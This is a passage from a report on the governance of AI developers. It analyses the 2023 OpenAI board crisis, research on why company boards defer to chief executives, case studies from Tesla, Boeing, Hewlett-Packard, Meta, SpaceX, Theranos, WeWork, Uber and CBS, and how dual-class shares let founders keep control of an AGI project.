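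It is less certain how much a better explanation would have achieved. Staff might have been more patient if the directors had described two or three documented incidents on the Friday, though some would still have thought the incidents too trivial to justify putting the company at risk. Toner said in 2024 that employees had believed the only options were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. A clear statement could have offered them a third option, but only if they trusted the people making it, and few employees knew the outside directors well.

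### The employees' shares

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of up to $90 billion, according to a news report cited by Aprill and colleagues. Many employees stood to turn large paper fortunes into cash. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Staff received an extra month to take part, according to a press headline from that period in an index kept by Gwern, a pseudonymous technology writer.

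The timing makes it very likely that money influenced some of the employees who signed the letter, though nobody has measured how many. But Brockman quit before there was any letter, and three researchers resigned on the first night, when leaving seemed likely to cost them money. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though he probably had as much money at stake as almost anyone.

An employee could also have signed for financial reasons without thinking that Altman was irreplaceable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her shares would be worth $1 million if he returned and $900,000 if a competent successor took over and everybody stayed. If most of her colleagues left, they would be worth nothing. She thinks there is an even chance of that if the board holds firm. Her shares are then worth an average of

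0.5 × $900,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $450,000

if the board wins, which is $550,000 less than if Altman returns. Only $100,000 of the difference comes from her opinion of Altman. The remaining $450,000 comes from her fear of what other people will do.

Every new signature gave the remaining employees more reason to fear an exodus, and so more reason to sign. The final total is therefore a poor measure of how much the staff admired Altman. Taylor later answered Toner's criticism by pointing out that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That shows the board had lost the staff's support, but a few dozen loyal and energetic people could have started the movement, and many of the others could have signed out of worry.

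### Dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's capital and the computing power it needed to train and run its models. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) described terms under which OpenAI would effectively hand control to Microsoft until it had repaid the investment. This was wrong about formal control, since Microsoft had no votes, but it proved closer to the truth about which side could hold out longer in a dispute.

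Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and could have threatened to cut it off, but there is little evidence that it made such a threat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly supported Altman but also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. The directors may still have worried about depending on Microsoft, because they could not have replaced so large a supplier quickly.

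The job offer is much better documented, and it probably mattered more. Before Sunday night, employees who wanted to leave would have had to find new jobs separately or wait for Altman to start a company, which would have needed money, computers and permission to use OpenAI's technology. Nadella could provide all of this at once. That week he said Microsoft already had the rights and the ability to continue the work by itself. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to hire the whole staff if his "primary goal" of returning to OpenAI had failed.

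Nadella's offer also meant that if the board held out and the staff left, they would carry on much the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. The directors would keep legal control of a company with few employees. Toner's remark about collapse and the mission makes most sense if the collapse would have stopped or slowed the work, but by Monday it would mainly have moved the work to Microsoft.

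### A board reduced to four

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the others couldn't agree on replacements. Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), suggests why. Altman had criticised Toner that autumn over a research paper in which she compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. If she had left, Altman, Brockman and a friendly Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats, a majority that could choose every future member.

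This is Gwern's inference about Altman's intentions, not an established fact. The vote count also depends on Sutskever, because without him Altman and Brockman would have had only two votes out of five. But the argument helps explain why the board hurried, since directors who thought they were about to lose their majority had a reason to act before they were ready.

With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained. After Sutskever changed his mind, the three who had not publicly recanted were still a majority and could legally have refused to reinstate Altman for as long as they liked, so losing Sutskever's vote didn't decide the outcome. The board was hurt more by losing his standing with the researchers, because he was the only one of the four whom they knew as a colleague and a scientist.

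A larger and more experienced board might have planned better and stayed united more easily, but it would still have faced the letter and Microsoft's offer. These causes worked together and can't be ranked precisely, but the threat of a mass departure to Microsoft finally forced the board to negotiate. The directors' silence helped make employees' support for that threat nearly unanimous, and the share sale made the threat more urgent.

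### What the same powers would have allowed

The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman could normally also have elected new directors, but they seem not to have used this option. Once the four agreed among themselves, they could have ended the long deadlock over vacancies without Altman's or Brockman's support. Adding three experienced outsiders would have made a board of nine, on which their side could lose two votes and still have a majority of five. Altman would have noticed, but he could not have outvoted them.

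The enlarged board could then have hired a law firm to investigate before deciding whether to dismiss Altman. Instead, its successors hired WilmerHale afterwards, and the investigation took about three months. Altman could hardly have kept full control during an inquiry into whether he had misled people, so the board might have put him on leave. A suspension would also have angered many employees, but it would have given them a date to wait for and Altman a chance to respond. If the findings were bad, the directors could have shown the staff firmer grounds for dismissing him than their own loss of trust.

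The directors also needed a successor who had seen the evidence and had agreed to keep the job under pressure. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and they apparently took this to mean that she would support the dismissal. But someone who complains about a manager in confidence may not be willing to replace him publicly. The directors could have asked her what she would do if the staff demanded Altman's return, and approached someone else if she hesitated.

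The board could also have eased part of the financial problem by promising on the Friday to support the share sale and honour existing grants. It couldn't compel outside investors to buy, but the promise would have removed one reason to think the directors were indifferent to the company's survival. Speaking confidentially with Nadella a few days earlier might have kept Microsoft neutral, though it might also have led to a leak.

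The board could also have taken milder steps by removing Altman as a director while keeping him as chief executive, appointing an independent chair and requiring the safety and legal teams to report to it directly. The settlement gave the outgoing directors part of this. Altman stayed off the board for more than three months, and two of the three people on the new board came from outside the company's previous leadership. Milder terms probably would not have solved the original problem, because a chief executive whom the directors didn't believe would still have controlled most of what they heard.

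A majority of OpenAI's board could choose the chief executive, but it could not make several hundred specialists work for that person when another company had offered to hire them all. Better procedure would have given the board more time and perhaps left the staff more divided, but it could not have removed the employees' right to resign or Microsoft's money and rights to the technology. The employees' threat to leave would have been weaker in a project with no rival employer.

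## Why do boards with full legal power often not use it?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive but could not make the decision last, and most boards never try to dismiss theirs. The finance professor Luke Taylor says in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that boards of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, fire about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year. He adds that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether this was too few. If most chief executives do their jobs well, a good board would rarely fire one. But some boards may be captured, meaning that they have the power to check management yet defer to it because of how their members get their seats, information and rewards.

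### How chief executives gain influence over directors

Shareholders formally elect directors, but the company usually puts forward one list of candidates and nobody runs against them. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, point out that the chief executive at the very least approves the list and shareholders almost always accept it. The two main US stock exchanges tightened their rules in 2002 and now require companies to have a majority of independent directors. Independent roughly means having no job at the company and no close business or family tie to it, so a friend of the chief executive can still qualify.

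The chief executive also controls much of what directors learn. Many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere, and managers write most of the papers that directors read before a meeting. Directors seldom discover misconduct themselves, so they depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists to find it. Aghion and Tirole noted that managers at odds with the board also have reason to withhold information.

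Directors may also hold back to protect their own pay and standing. A director who proposes dismissing the chief executive and finds no allies may lose the seat, which can be worth a great deal. *It's Not DE, It's You* (Petty, Albano and McKissick, 2024) describes a $735 million settlement in which Tesla directors returned pay after shareholders accused them of unjust enrichment. A settlement doesn't prove the accusation, but people with that much to lose have a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever influences their reappointment.

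### Bargaining for a friendlier board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board could monitor a chief executive who helps to choose its members. Their model has five steps:

1. The chief executive runs the company for a time, and the board uses the results to revise its opinion of his ability.
2. The board either replaces him or bargains with him over his salary and over who will fill vacant seats.
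3. The board that results from this bargain decides whether to investigate his ability further, which is costly. The more independent the directors are, the more willing they are to do it.
4. If the board learns something bad enough, it replaces him.
5. The company earns profits that depend on the ability of whoever is now in charge.

The chief executive values the job itself, beyond his pay, and further investigation by the board can only put it at risk, so he wants a less independent board. He can bargain only if his results were good, because then he is probably better than anyone the board could hire instead, and the board has to offer him something to keep him.

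The board could offer the chief executive more salary, but adding friendlier directors costs the company less at first. This is because the existing directors think their board is already about as independent as it should be, and a small move away from the best level does little harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 10-point cut in the share of independent seats costs the company 1, the next costs 3 and the next 5, while the chief executive values each cut as much as 5 in salary. The board would rather give up 20 points of independence, which costs the company 4, than pay him 10 more in salary.

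Success also makes investigation look less useful. Suppose that a good chief executive is worth 100 more to the company than an average replacement, and a bad one 100 less. If a new chief executive is equally likely to be good or bad, finding out which is worth 50 on average, because the board would keep a good one and replace a bad one. After several strong years, the board might put the chance that he is good at 90 per cent. Finding out is now worth only 10, since nine times out of ten it would change nothing. If an investigation costs 20, the board will investigate a new chief executive but not an established one.

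A board can leave its power unused without anyone being corrupt or lazy, because each decision makes sense to the people making it. The leader's bargaining power depends on how he compares with possible successors, so an AGI project would have a problem if very few people could credibly take over. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would weaken the bargain between leader and board by giving appointments to the president and the Senate, although a successful leader could still lobby them.

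### Evidence from company boards

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) tested these ideas in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, using 87,734 annual records of US companies from 1918 to 2011. As predicted, boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer he stayed, especially after good results. But the effect was so small that, at the average rate, a chief executive would need about 70 years to turn one independent seat on a ten-member board into a dependent one. The strongest predictor of a board's independence was its independence decades earlier, which suggests that the first appointments to a new board deserve particular care.

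Boards used to become less independent the longer a chief executive stayed. That pattern disappeared after the 2002 rules, but chief executives instead grew more likely to become board chair the longer they stayed. Hermalin and Weisbach had predicted something similar, arguing that reforms would change little if they didn't alter the bargaining between chief executives and boards.

Graham and colleagues compared share prices after chief executives died in office, since boards don't choose when that happens. Prices did about 3 per cent better after the death of a powerful chief executive (a founder, a board chair or someone with long tenure) than after the death of a less powerful one. This fits poorly with the model, because investors should have regretted losing powerful chief executives more if they had earned their power through superior ability. The result fits better with the explanation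 that these leaders had become hard to remove.

Formal independence may also be the wrong thing to measure. Coles and colleagues instead counted "co-opted" directors, those who had joined after the chief executive took office. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69 per cent of directors were independent, but 47 per cent were co-opted, and many were both.

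Companies were more likely to replace their chief executive after poor share returns, but this link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation higher, or about three seats in ten. The proportion of independent directors made no clear difference to the link. A chief executive can therefore gain influence over a board without any change in the number of independent directors.

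One weakness of the study is that it counts every departure before the age of 60 as forced, because firms rarely admit to firing a chief executive. Its main result is also about how closely departures follow bad returns, so it doesn't show that co-opted boards dismiss fewer chief executives overall. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the later literature, cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2019) that they do. To test whether co-option was the cause, Coles and colleagues looked at companies that had to add independent directors to comply with the 2002 rules. These directors counted as co-opted, even though their seats came from the rules and not from the chief executive's influence. The results were broadly the same.

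Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated that the average board acts as if replacing its chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and fires him if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, then calculated how high that cost would have to be for boards to fire chief executives as rarely as they do. He attributed most of it to entrenchment, meaning the board's own reluctance, and a smaller part to real costs such as severance pay. Without entrenchment, he estimated, shareholder value would be 3 per cent higher. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, estimated that the cost of switching chief executives reduces the median company's value by 4.8 per cent.

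Both estimates depend heavily on their models. If a board keeps a chief executive for a good reason that Taylor's model omits, the decision would look like entrenchment. He also notes that shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a talented leader.

*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) suggests that boards remove chief executives for poor performance more often than earlier studies found. Jenter and Lewellen studied 2,727 departures among 2,977 companies between 1993 and 2011, without trying to classify each one as forced or voluntary. In the best-performing tenth of companies, about 8 per cent of chief executives left each year, presumably for reasons other than bad results. In the worst tenth, about 18 per cent left. They attributed the difference to poor performance and, applying the same reasoning across the sample, estimated that poor performance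 caused 38 to 55 per cent of all departures. That is about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced.

Boards probably prompt many quiet retirements, so counts of public dismissals understate how often boards remove chief executives. But the estimate also includes chief executives who quit without any pressure, and more than four-fifths of those in the worst-performing tenth of companies kept their jobs each year. Departures also rose around corporate misconduct and campaigns by activist investors, so outside pressure seems to make boards more willing to act. Share prices give these boards a frequent, public measure of failure, whereas a board judging the safety of AGI might not see a comparable signal until something had gone wrong.

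### Tesla's 2018 pay award

In 2018 Tesla's board granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, share options that could be worth $55.8 billion if the company met certain targets. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Case Lays Blueprint for Companies to Safeguard Executive Pay* (2024) put the plan at 250 times the median pay for comparable executives. The board was free to refuse the plan, since Musk owned 21.9 per cent of Tesla and could not outvote the other shareholders.

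A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. Delaware judges normally defer to directors' business decisions, but when someone who controls the company is on the other side of the deal, the directors must prove that the terms and the process were entirely fair. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most major US company disputes, therefore had to decide whether someone with about a fifth of the shares controlled Tesla.

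In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay award. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024) lists her reasons, which included his status as a "Superstar CEO", his close relationships with directors and his influence over the process. He set the timing, and the two sides barely negotiated. He also made the first proposal, according to Business Law Today's *Del. Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Musk's $55.8B Tesla Compensation Plan*. The court found that most of the board, including the pay committee, was not truly independent of him. Fenwick's *Delaware Chancery Court Orders Recission of Elon Musk Moonshot Grant* notes that the directors included his brother and several friends and longstanding business associates.

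McCormick cancelled the award. Shareholders had approved it in 2018 with 73 per cent of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother, but she found that Tesla had not told them enough about the directors' ties to him. Tesla held another vote in June 2024 and sent shareholders her opinion beforehand. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* recounts that they approved the award again. McCormick refused to change her ruling because the trial was over.

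The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Tesla CEO Compensation Plan* (2025), it reasoned that cancelling a contract should put both sides back where they started, which was impossible after Musk had worked for six years and met every target. The judges overturned the remedy without clearly endorsing or rejecting the finding of breach, and said they had "varying views on the liability determination" (O'Connell, *Current Month (December 2025)*, 2025). Tornetta's lawyers therefore seem to put it too strongly in Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025), which says the court affirmed that the directors breached their duties and awarded nominal damages.

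Tesla's board made little effort to find out whether Musk would have done the same work for less. He already owned 21.9 per cent of the shares, so he stood to gain almost $11 billion from every $50 billion increase in the company's value. His supporters can fairly say that Tesla met its targets and that informed shareholders approved his pay deal. The case took seven and a half years, and by then the Supreme Court thought it was too late to undo the directors' decision.

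### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving a faulty sensor reading. Most of Boeing's directors counted as independent, but they had no regular way of learning about safety problems.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and obtained internal records. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed. At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' account was true. On that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't set aside regular time to discuss it, and no rule required managers to report safety problems to the directors. Employees had raised concerns inside the company, but these did not reach the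 board. After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. Management kept telling them the aircraft was safe.

The directors settled the case before trial in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear concerns from some employees.

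Boeing's board could have halted deliveries or dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, at any time, but it had little reason to consider either while the reports it received were mostly about production, costs and sales. This failure could have occurred even without ties of friendship. The board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. Its legal duty to monitor safety risks gave shareholders grounds to sue afterwards, but had not ensured that the board received safety reports beforehand.

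### A dismissal that lasted

Mark Hurd was chief executive and chair of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, and investors admired him for cutting costs and roughly doubling the share price in five years. In June 2010 a former contractor accused him of sexual harassment. The board had outside lawyers investigate, and they found no breach of the company's harassment policy but found inaccurate expense reports that had concealed his relationship with her. Hurd disputed responsibility for the reports, but he resigned under pressure from the board that August and never returned.

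Hewlett-Packard's directors did several things that OpenAI's did not. They finished an investigation before they acted, and they could point to a specific breach of written rules. The finance chief, Cathie Lesjak, became interim chief executive and said she did not want the permanent job. The company raised its profit forecast on the same day, which reassured people that the business itself was sound.

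Hurd's position was also weaker than Altman's. Hewlett-Packard had about 300,000 employees, most of whom had no personal connection to him, and they could sell their shares on the stock market whoever was in charge. Oracle, a competitor, hired Hurd within weeks but did not offer to hire the rest of the company. We can't tell from a single case which difference mattered most, though the lack of a mass exit probably mattered more than the quality of the announcement.

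The decision was still expensive. The shares fell about 8 per cent on the next trading day, and the board dismissed Hurd's permanent successor after eleven months. Hurd's departure also shows why researchers find dismissals hard to count. Coles and colleagues' age rule would treat it as forced because he was 53, but it would not be performance-induced in Jenter and Lewellen's sense because the company was doing well.

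### When deference is sensible

Managers usually know more about the business than directors do, so a board that often overruled them would make many mistakes. Friendly boards may also encourage useful risks. In *The bright side of co-opted boards*, companies with more co-opted independent directors produced more innovation, and their chief executives' pay and jobs depended less on results. The study suggests that managers experiment more if one failure won't get them fired. Coles and colleagues found the same weak link between results and dismissal but took it as a sign of poor monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, since protection from dismissal helps managers whether or not their experiments are worth the risk.

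The argument works best when a manager's knowledge is relevant, his interests are close to the board's, and mistakes are small enough to correct. It is weak when he is negotiating his own pay, as at Tesla, because he may use what he knows to get more from the company. It didn't apply to Hurd's expense reports, which an accountant could check without knowing how to run a computer company. At Boeing, the directors had arranged to receive so little other evidence that they couldn't weigh the managers' judgement against it.

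A good record can also mislead a board about a different kind of risk. Years of successful products are evidence that a leader can build products, but much weaker evidence that he would stop a dangerous one. The size of the possible loss matters too. In the earlier example, the board was 90 per cent sure of its chief executive and a bad one would cause a loss of only 100, so an investigation costing 20 was not worthwhile. If the loss would be 500, the same investigation would be worth 50, and the board should investigate even though its opinion of him hasn't changed. It would have to do so before the loss occurred, using some evidence that did not come from him.

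## How do founders keep control through special shares?

Tesla's directors deferred to a chief executive who held about a fifth of the votes. Many technology founders hold more than half, so they can replace any director who stops deferring to them. They usually get that majority from dual-class shares. Founders and insiders typically hold shares with 10 or 20 votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote each, as Fortune (2026) explained when SpaceX was considering the structure.

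### The arithmetic of control

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder has *kf* votes and the others have 1 − *f*. The founder therefore has a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, which means

*f* > 1/(*k* + 1).

| Votes per founder's share | Equity needed for control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50 per cent | An ordinary company |
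| 10 | More than 9.1 per cent | Meta |
| 20 | More than 4.8 per cent | WeWork's first listing plan |
| 100 | More than 1 per cent | Theranos |
| 1,000 | More than 0.1 per cent | Bostrom's illustration for AGI Corp |

These are minimums, because early investors often hold high-vote shares too, and the founder then needs a larger stake.

The structure lets a founder raise a lot of money without losing control. If a founder's 20 shares carry ten votes each and the company's other 80 shares carry one, she has 200 of 280 votes, or 71 per cent. If the company then sells another 100 one-vote shares, she owns only 10 per cent of it but still has 200 of 380 votes, or 53 per cent.

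A founder's incentives change as her stake shrinks. If a decision costs the company 100 and gives her a private benefit of 20, a founder who owns half the shares loses 50 and has no reason to make it. One who owns 10 per cent loses only 10 on her shares, so she gains 10 overall.

A founder with most of the votes can usually fill every seat on the board. The directors may still have the legal right to dismiss her as chief executive, but she can elect new directors who will reappoint her. Stock exchanges class such a business as a "controlled company" and do not require a majority of its directors to be independent.

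### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chair and chief executive of Meta, which develops AI models. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the May 2026 annual meeting, put his holding at 3.42 billion votes. Meta reported a turnout of 92.19 per cent, with 1.76 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares represented. These figures imply that he holds 60.8 per cent of all votes. If his votes all come from ten-vote shares, he owns about 13.5 per cent of the equity.

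At that meeting, shareholders proposed moving to one vote per share and suggested phasing out the special votes within seven years. PRI, an investor network, reproduces the proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. It received 26.5 per cent of the vote, but more than three-quarters when Zuckerberg's votes are excluded. Shareholders had rejected a similar proposal in 2015, when he controlled 55 per cent of the votes, according to Fortune (2015).

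Barchart reported that all ten shareholder proposals failed and that every director won at least 82 per cent support. But Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee responsible for pay and board nominations, won only 56.3 per cent when the newsletter excluded Zuckerberg's votes. A proposal on child safety and executive pay would have failed even without his votes, since its support would have risen only from 3.4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

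Three months later, Meta agreed to settle a lawsuit in which US states accused it of designing its apps to addict children and hiding the risks. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, set a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, and give an independent auditor extensive access to information. The auditor may speak directly to the state attorneys general. Meta denies the allegations, and the agreement needed court approval when RTTNews reported it in *Meta Agrees To Up To $17 Bln Settlement With States* (2026). The title of Brady's *Meta's $18 billion settlement won't be enough to escape its trust problem* (2026) gives a higher figure.

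The terms that NPR and RTTNews list would change Meta's products and let an outsider inspect them, but they would not reduce Zuckerberg's votes. He owns 13.5 per cent of Meta, so he would bear about $2.3 billion of a $17 billion payment, and the other shareholders, who can't outvote him, would bear the rest.

Shareholders had also sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders for failing to oversee users' privacy, seeking more than $8 billion for the company. The defendants settled for $190 million, which their insurers paid, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*. They settled just before the trial's second day, so Zuckerberg never testified, according to tportal's *Facebook je zloupotrijebio podatke milijuna korisnika*.

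### SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's voting power after the sale at 82.4 per cent, or 82.3 per cent if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares offered to them. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), issued in Europe two days later, gives 83.6 per cent. But combining the share counts in the European document with the totals in the American one gives him 82.4 per cent of the votes and 46.4 per cent of the equity.

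Those figures include 1.3 billion shares that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. He earns a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Without the unearned shares, he would still have about 78 per cent of the votes.

Under SpaceX's charter, holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51 per cent of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. They therefore control the board even if they own less than the 9.1 per cent of shares needed for a majority of votes. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or as a director, so SpaceX's board lacks even the formal authority to remove its chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used in 2023.

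Other shareholders have few ways to object. To sue directors on the company's behalf, they need 3 per cent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A shareholder proposal has a similar threshold, and its sponsors must also solicit holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. They would have to include Musk, because all other shareholders together hold less than 18 per cent.

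### Eminent directors at Theranos and WeWork

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its board included the former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the retired general James Mattis. Few of its directors knew much about laboratory testing. According to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), an earlier board decided in 2008 to replace the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it in about two hours. In 2013 she obtained 100 votes for each of her shares, which gave her more than 99 per cent of the votes. Shultz later testified that the board never took votes because voting would have been pointless.

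The directors could still have asked an independent laboratory to check the technology, or resigned and explained why. Shultz's grandson, who worked at Theranos, warned him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. Starting in 2015, Carreyrou's reporting and government inspectors exposed the problem. Holmes gave up her voting control in 2018 to settle a fraud case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

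The directors of WeWork, which rented out shared offices, had more relevant experience. They included an early investor from the venture capital firm Benchmark and a senior executive of SoftBank, its largest backer. They still let WeWork lease buildings partly owned by its founder, Adam Neumann. Under WeWork's listing documents of August 2019, his shares carried 20 votes each, and investors balked at the losses, the conflicts of interest and his control. Neumann could have replaced directors who opposed him, but WeWork was running out of cash. He resigned as chief executive in September and accepted three votes per share.

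WeWork's directors gained real authority because the company needed money, and the founder's votes could not provide it. A founder who has already raised enough money is harder to pressure this way. SpaceX expected its share sale to bring in $74.4 billion.

### Why Uber's investors succeeded and CBS's directors failed

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, also had shares with ten votes each, but he did not have a majority on his own. Benchmark later put his voting power at about 16 per cent, and he relied on allies for the rest. In June 2017, after months of scandals over harassment and the company's conduct, five investors with about 40 per cent of the votes demanded in a letter that he resign, and he did so within a day.

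Kalanick kept the right to fill three seats on Uber's board, which he had been granted in 2016. He took one himself when he resigned as chief executive, and filled the other two in September 2017 without consulting the other directors. Benchmark had already sued him over that right. The dispute ended when SoftBank agreed to invest and Uber's shareholders accepted one vote per share, a change that took effect in January 2018.

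The broadcaster CBS had a much more entrenched controller. National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, held about 80 per cent of the votes with about 10 per cent of the equity. CBS's independent directors feared that Shari Redstone would force a merger with Viacom, which her family also controlled. In May 2018 they planned to give every shareholder new voting shares, which would have cut the family's share of the votes to less than a quarter.

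The directors asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering before the board could meet. Before the court ruled, National Amusements used its votes to rewrite CBS's bylaws so that such a share issue needed the support of 90 per cent of the board. The court refused to intervene in advance, reasoning that a controlling shareholder may normally protect its control and that the directors could challenge particular actions later. The directors approved the plan anyway, subject to the court's permission, but dropped it in a settlement that September. CBS merged with Viacom in 2019.

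Kalanick's opponents could plausibly win over his allies, and unlike the Redstones, he could not change the rules alone. The CBS directors also had a better legal argument than many boards would have, because they were resisting a merger between two companies with the same controller. An AGI board that objected to a founder's judgement about risk might have no comparable conflict of interest to cite in court.

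### Do special votes help companies?

Defenders of special shares say that founders need protection from impatient investors. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that a founder may see value in a plan before anyone else can verify it. Shareholders who could dismiss her might end a good plan too early, and if she expects this, she may never try the plan.

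The evidence suggests that any advantage fades. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but that the premium disappeared within about six to nine years. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared 157 dual-class listings and found that, seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special votes traded at a substantial discount to those whose special votes were due to end.

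Companies choose their own voting rules, so the differences between them may partly reflect the kinds of founder who insist on permanent control. Share prices also reflect what investors expect to earn, and the most profitable choice may not be the safest. The studies are stronger evidence that a founder's judgement loses its advantage over time than that giving every share one vote would make a dangerous technology safer.

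In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel proposed that special voting rights end after a fixed period, perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them. They argue that a founder's skills may become outdated, and that she bears less of the loss from bad decisions as her stake falls. She also has little reason to give up control voluntarily, because she would lose all its private benefits and receive only a fraction of any gain in the company's value.

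Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any number of years is arbitrary, and that a founder facing a deadline may protect herself at the company's expense. They prefer clauses triggered by events, such as the founder's death, departure or sale of most of her shares. Letting shareholders vote to extend the deadline answers part of their objection, because shareholders could keep a founder they trusted. But an event clause doesn't end the control of a founder who stays, keeps her shares and becomes worse at the job.

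### Delaware's new law and the move to Texas

Courts can restrain controlling founders mainly when the founders do business with their own companies. Delaware narrowed that restraint in March 2025 with a law called SB 21. A shareholder now counts as controlling only with a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power. Musk's 21.9 per cent of Tesla would not have made him a controlling shareholder under this test.

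The law also protects most deals between a company and its controller if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves them. One approval is not enough when the controller is buying out the public shareholders, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The legislature passed the law partly in response to *In re Match Group*, a 2024 decision that extended strict review to more of these deals (Klehr Harrison, 2026).

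A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the law after the company bought $117 million of assets from its controller. He argued that the law unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and eliminated existing claims, according to Mondaq. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. It held that the Court of Chancery can still hear claims that directors breached their duties, and that the legislature may change how judges review those claims. The law also covers older deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025.

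Supporters think that companies need predictable rules and that a disinterested committee can bargain properly. Critics reply that the founder elects the directors who sit on the committee. Both could be right about different boards, but the committee offers less protection the more control the founder has.

Delaware was also trying to keep companies from leaving. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) links the ruling to concern about "DExit", or companies moving to other states. Tesla moved to Texas after the first ruling against Musk's pay, SpaceX had already moved there, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced the same move in 2025.

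Texas allows listed companies to adopt SpaceX's 3 per cent threshold for shareholder lawsuits, and a federal court has enforced a similar rule at another company. Shareholders who sue must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A reckless decision made in good faith would probably not qualify.

### Founder control and a safety mission

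Suppose the founder of an AGI developer wants to delay a profitable model for a year because its safety tests are inconclusive. If investors held most of the votes, they could elect directors who would replace her. Special shares that gave her most of the votes would let her outvote the investors and block a takeover by a less careful company. This is the best argument for entrenching a founder, and it is stronger for AGI than for most products because the investors would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

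But the special votes belong to the founder and would protect whatever she wanted. If she changed her mind and released the model early, a cautious board could not stop her, and cautious shareholders could not replace the board. She might also die or sell her shares. SpaceX warns investors that if Musk disposed of enough Class B shares, another holder could take control of the board and change the company's strategy.

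A charter could protect the project's caution without protecting the founder's job. Her extra votes might count only against a takeover or a weakening of the safety rules, while the board kept the power to dismiss her. She could still use the veto to bargain over other matters. A time limit would be harder to set. Ten years may be reasonable for a software company, but a developer could build AGI well before then, so the charter might have to end her special votes once the AI reaches a defined level of capability.

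## Can directors owe a legal duty to humanity or to member states?

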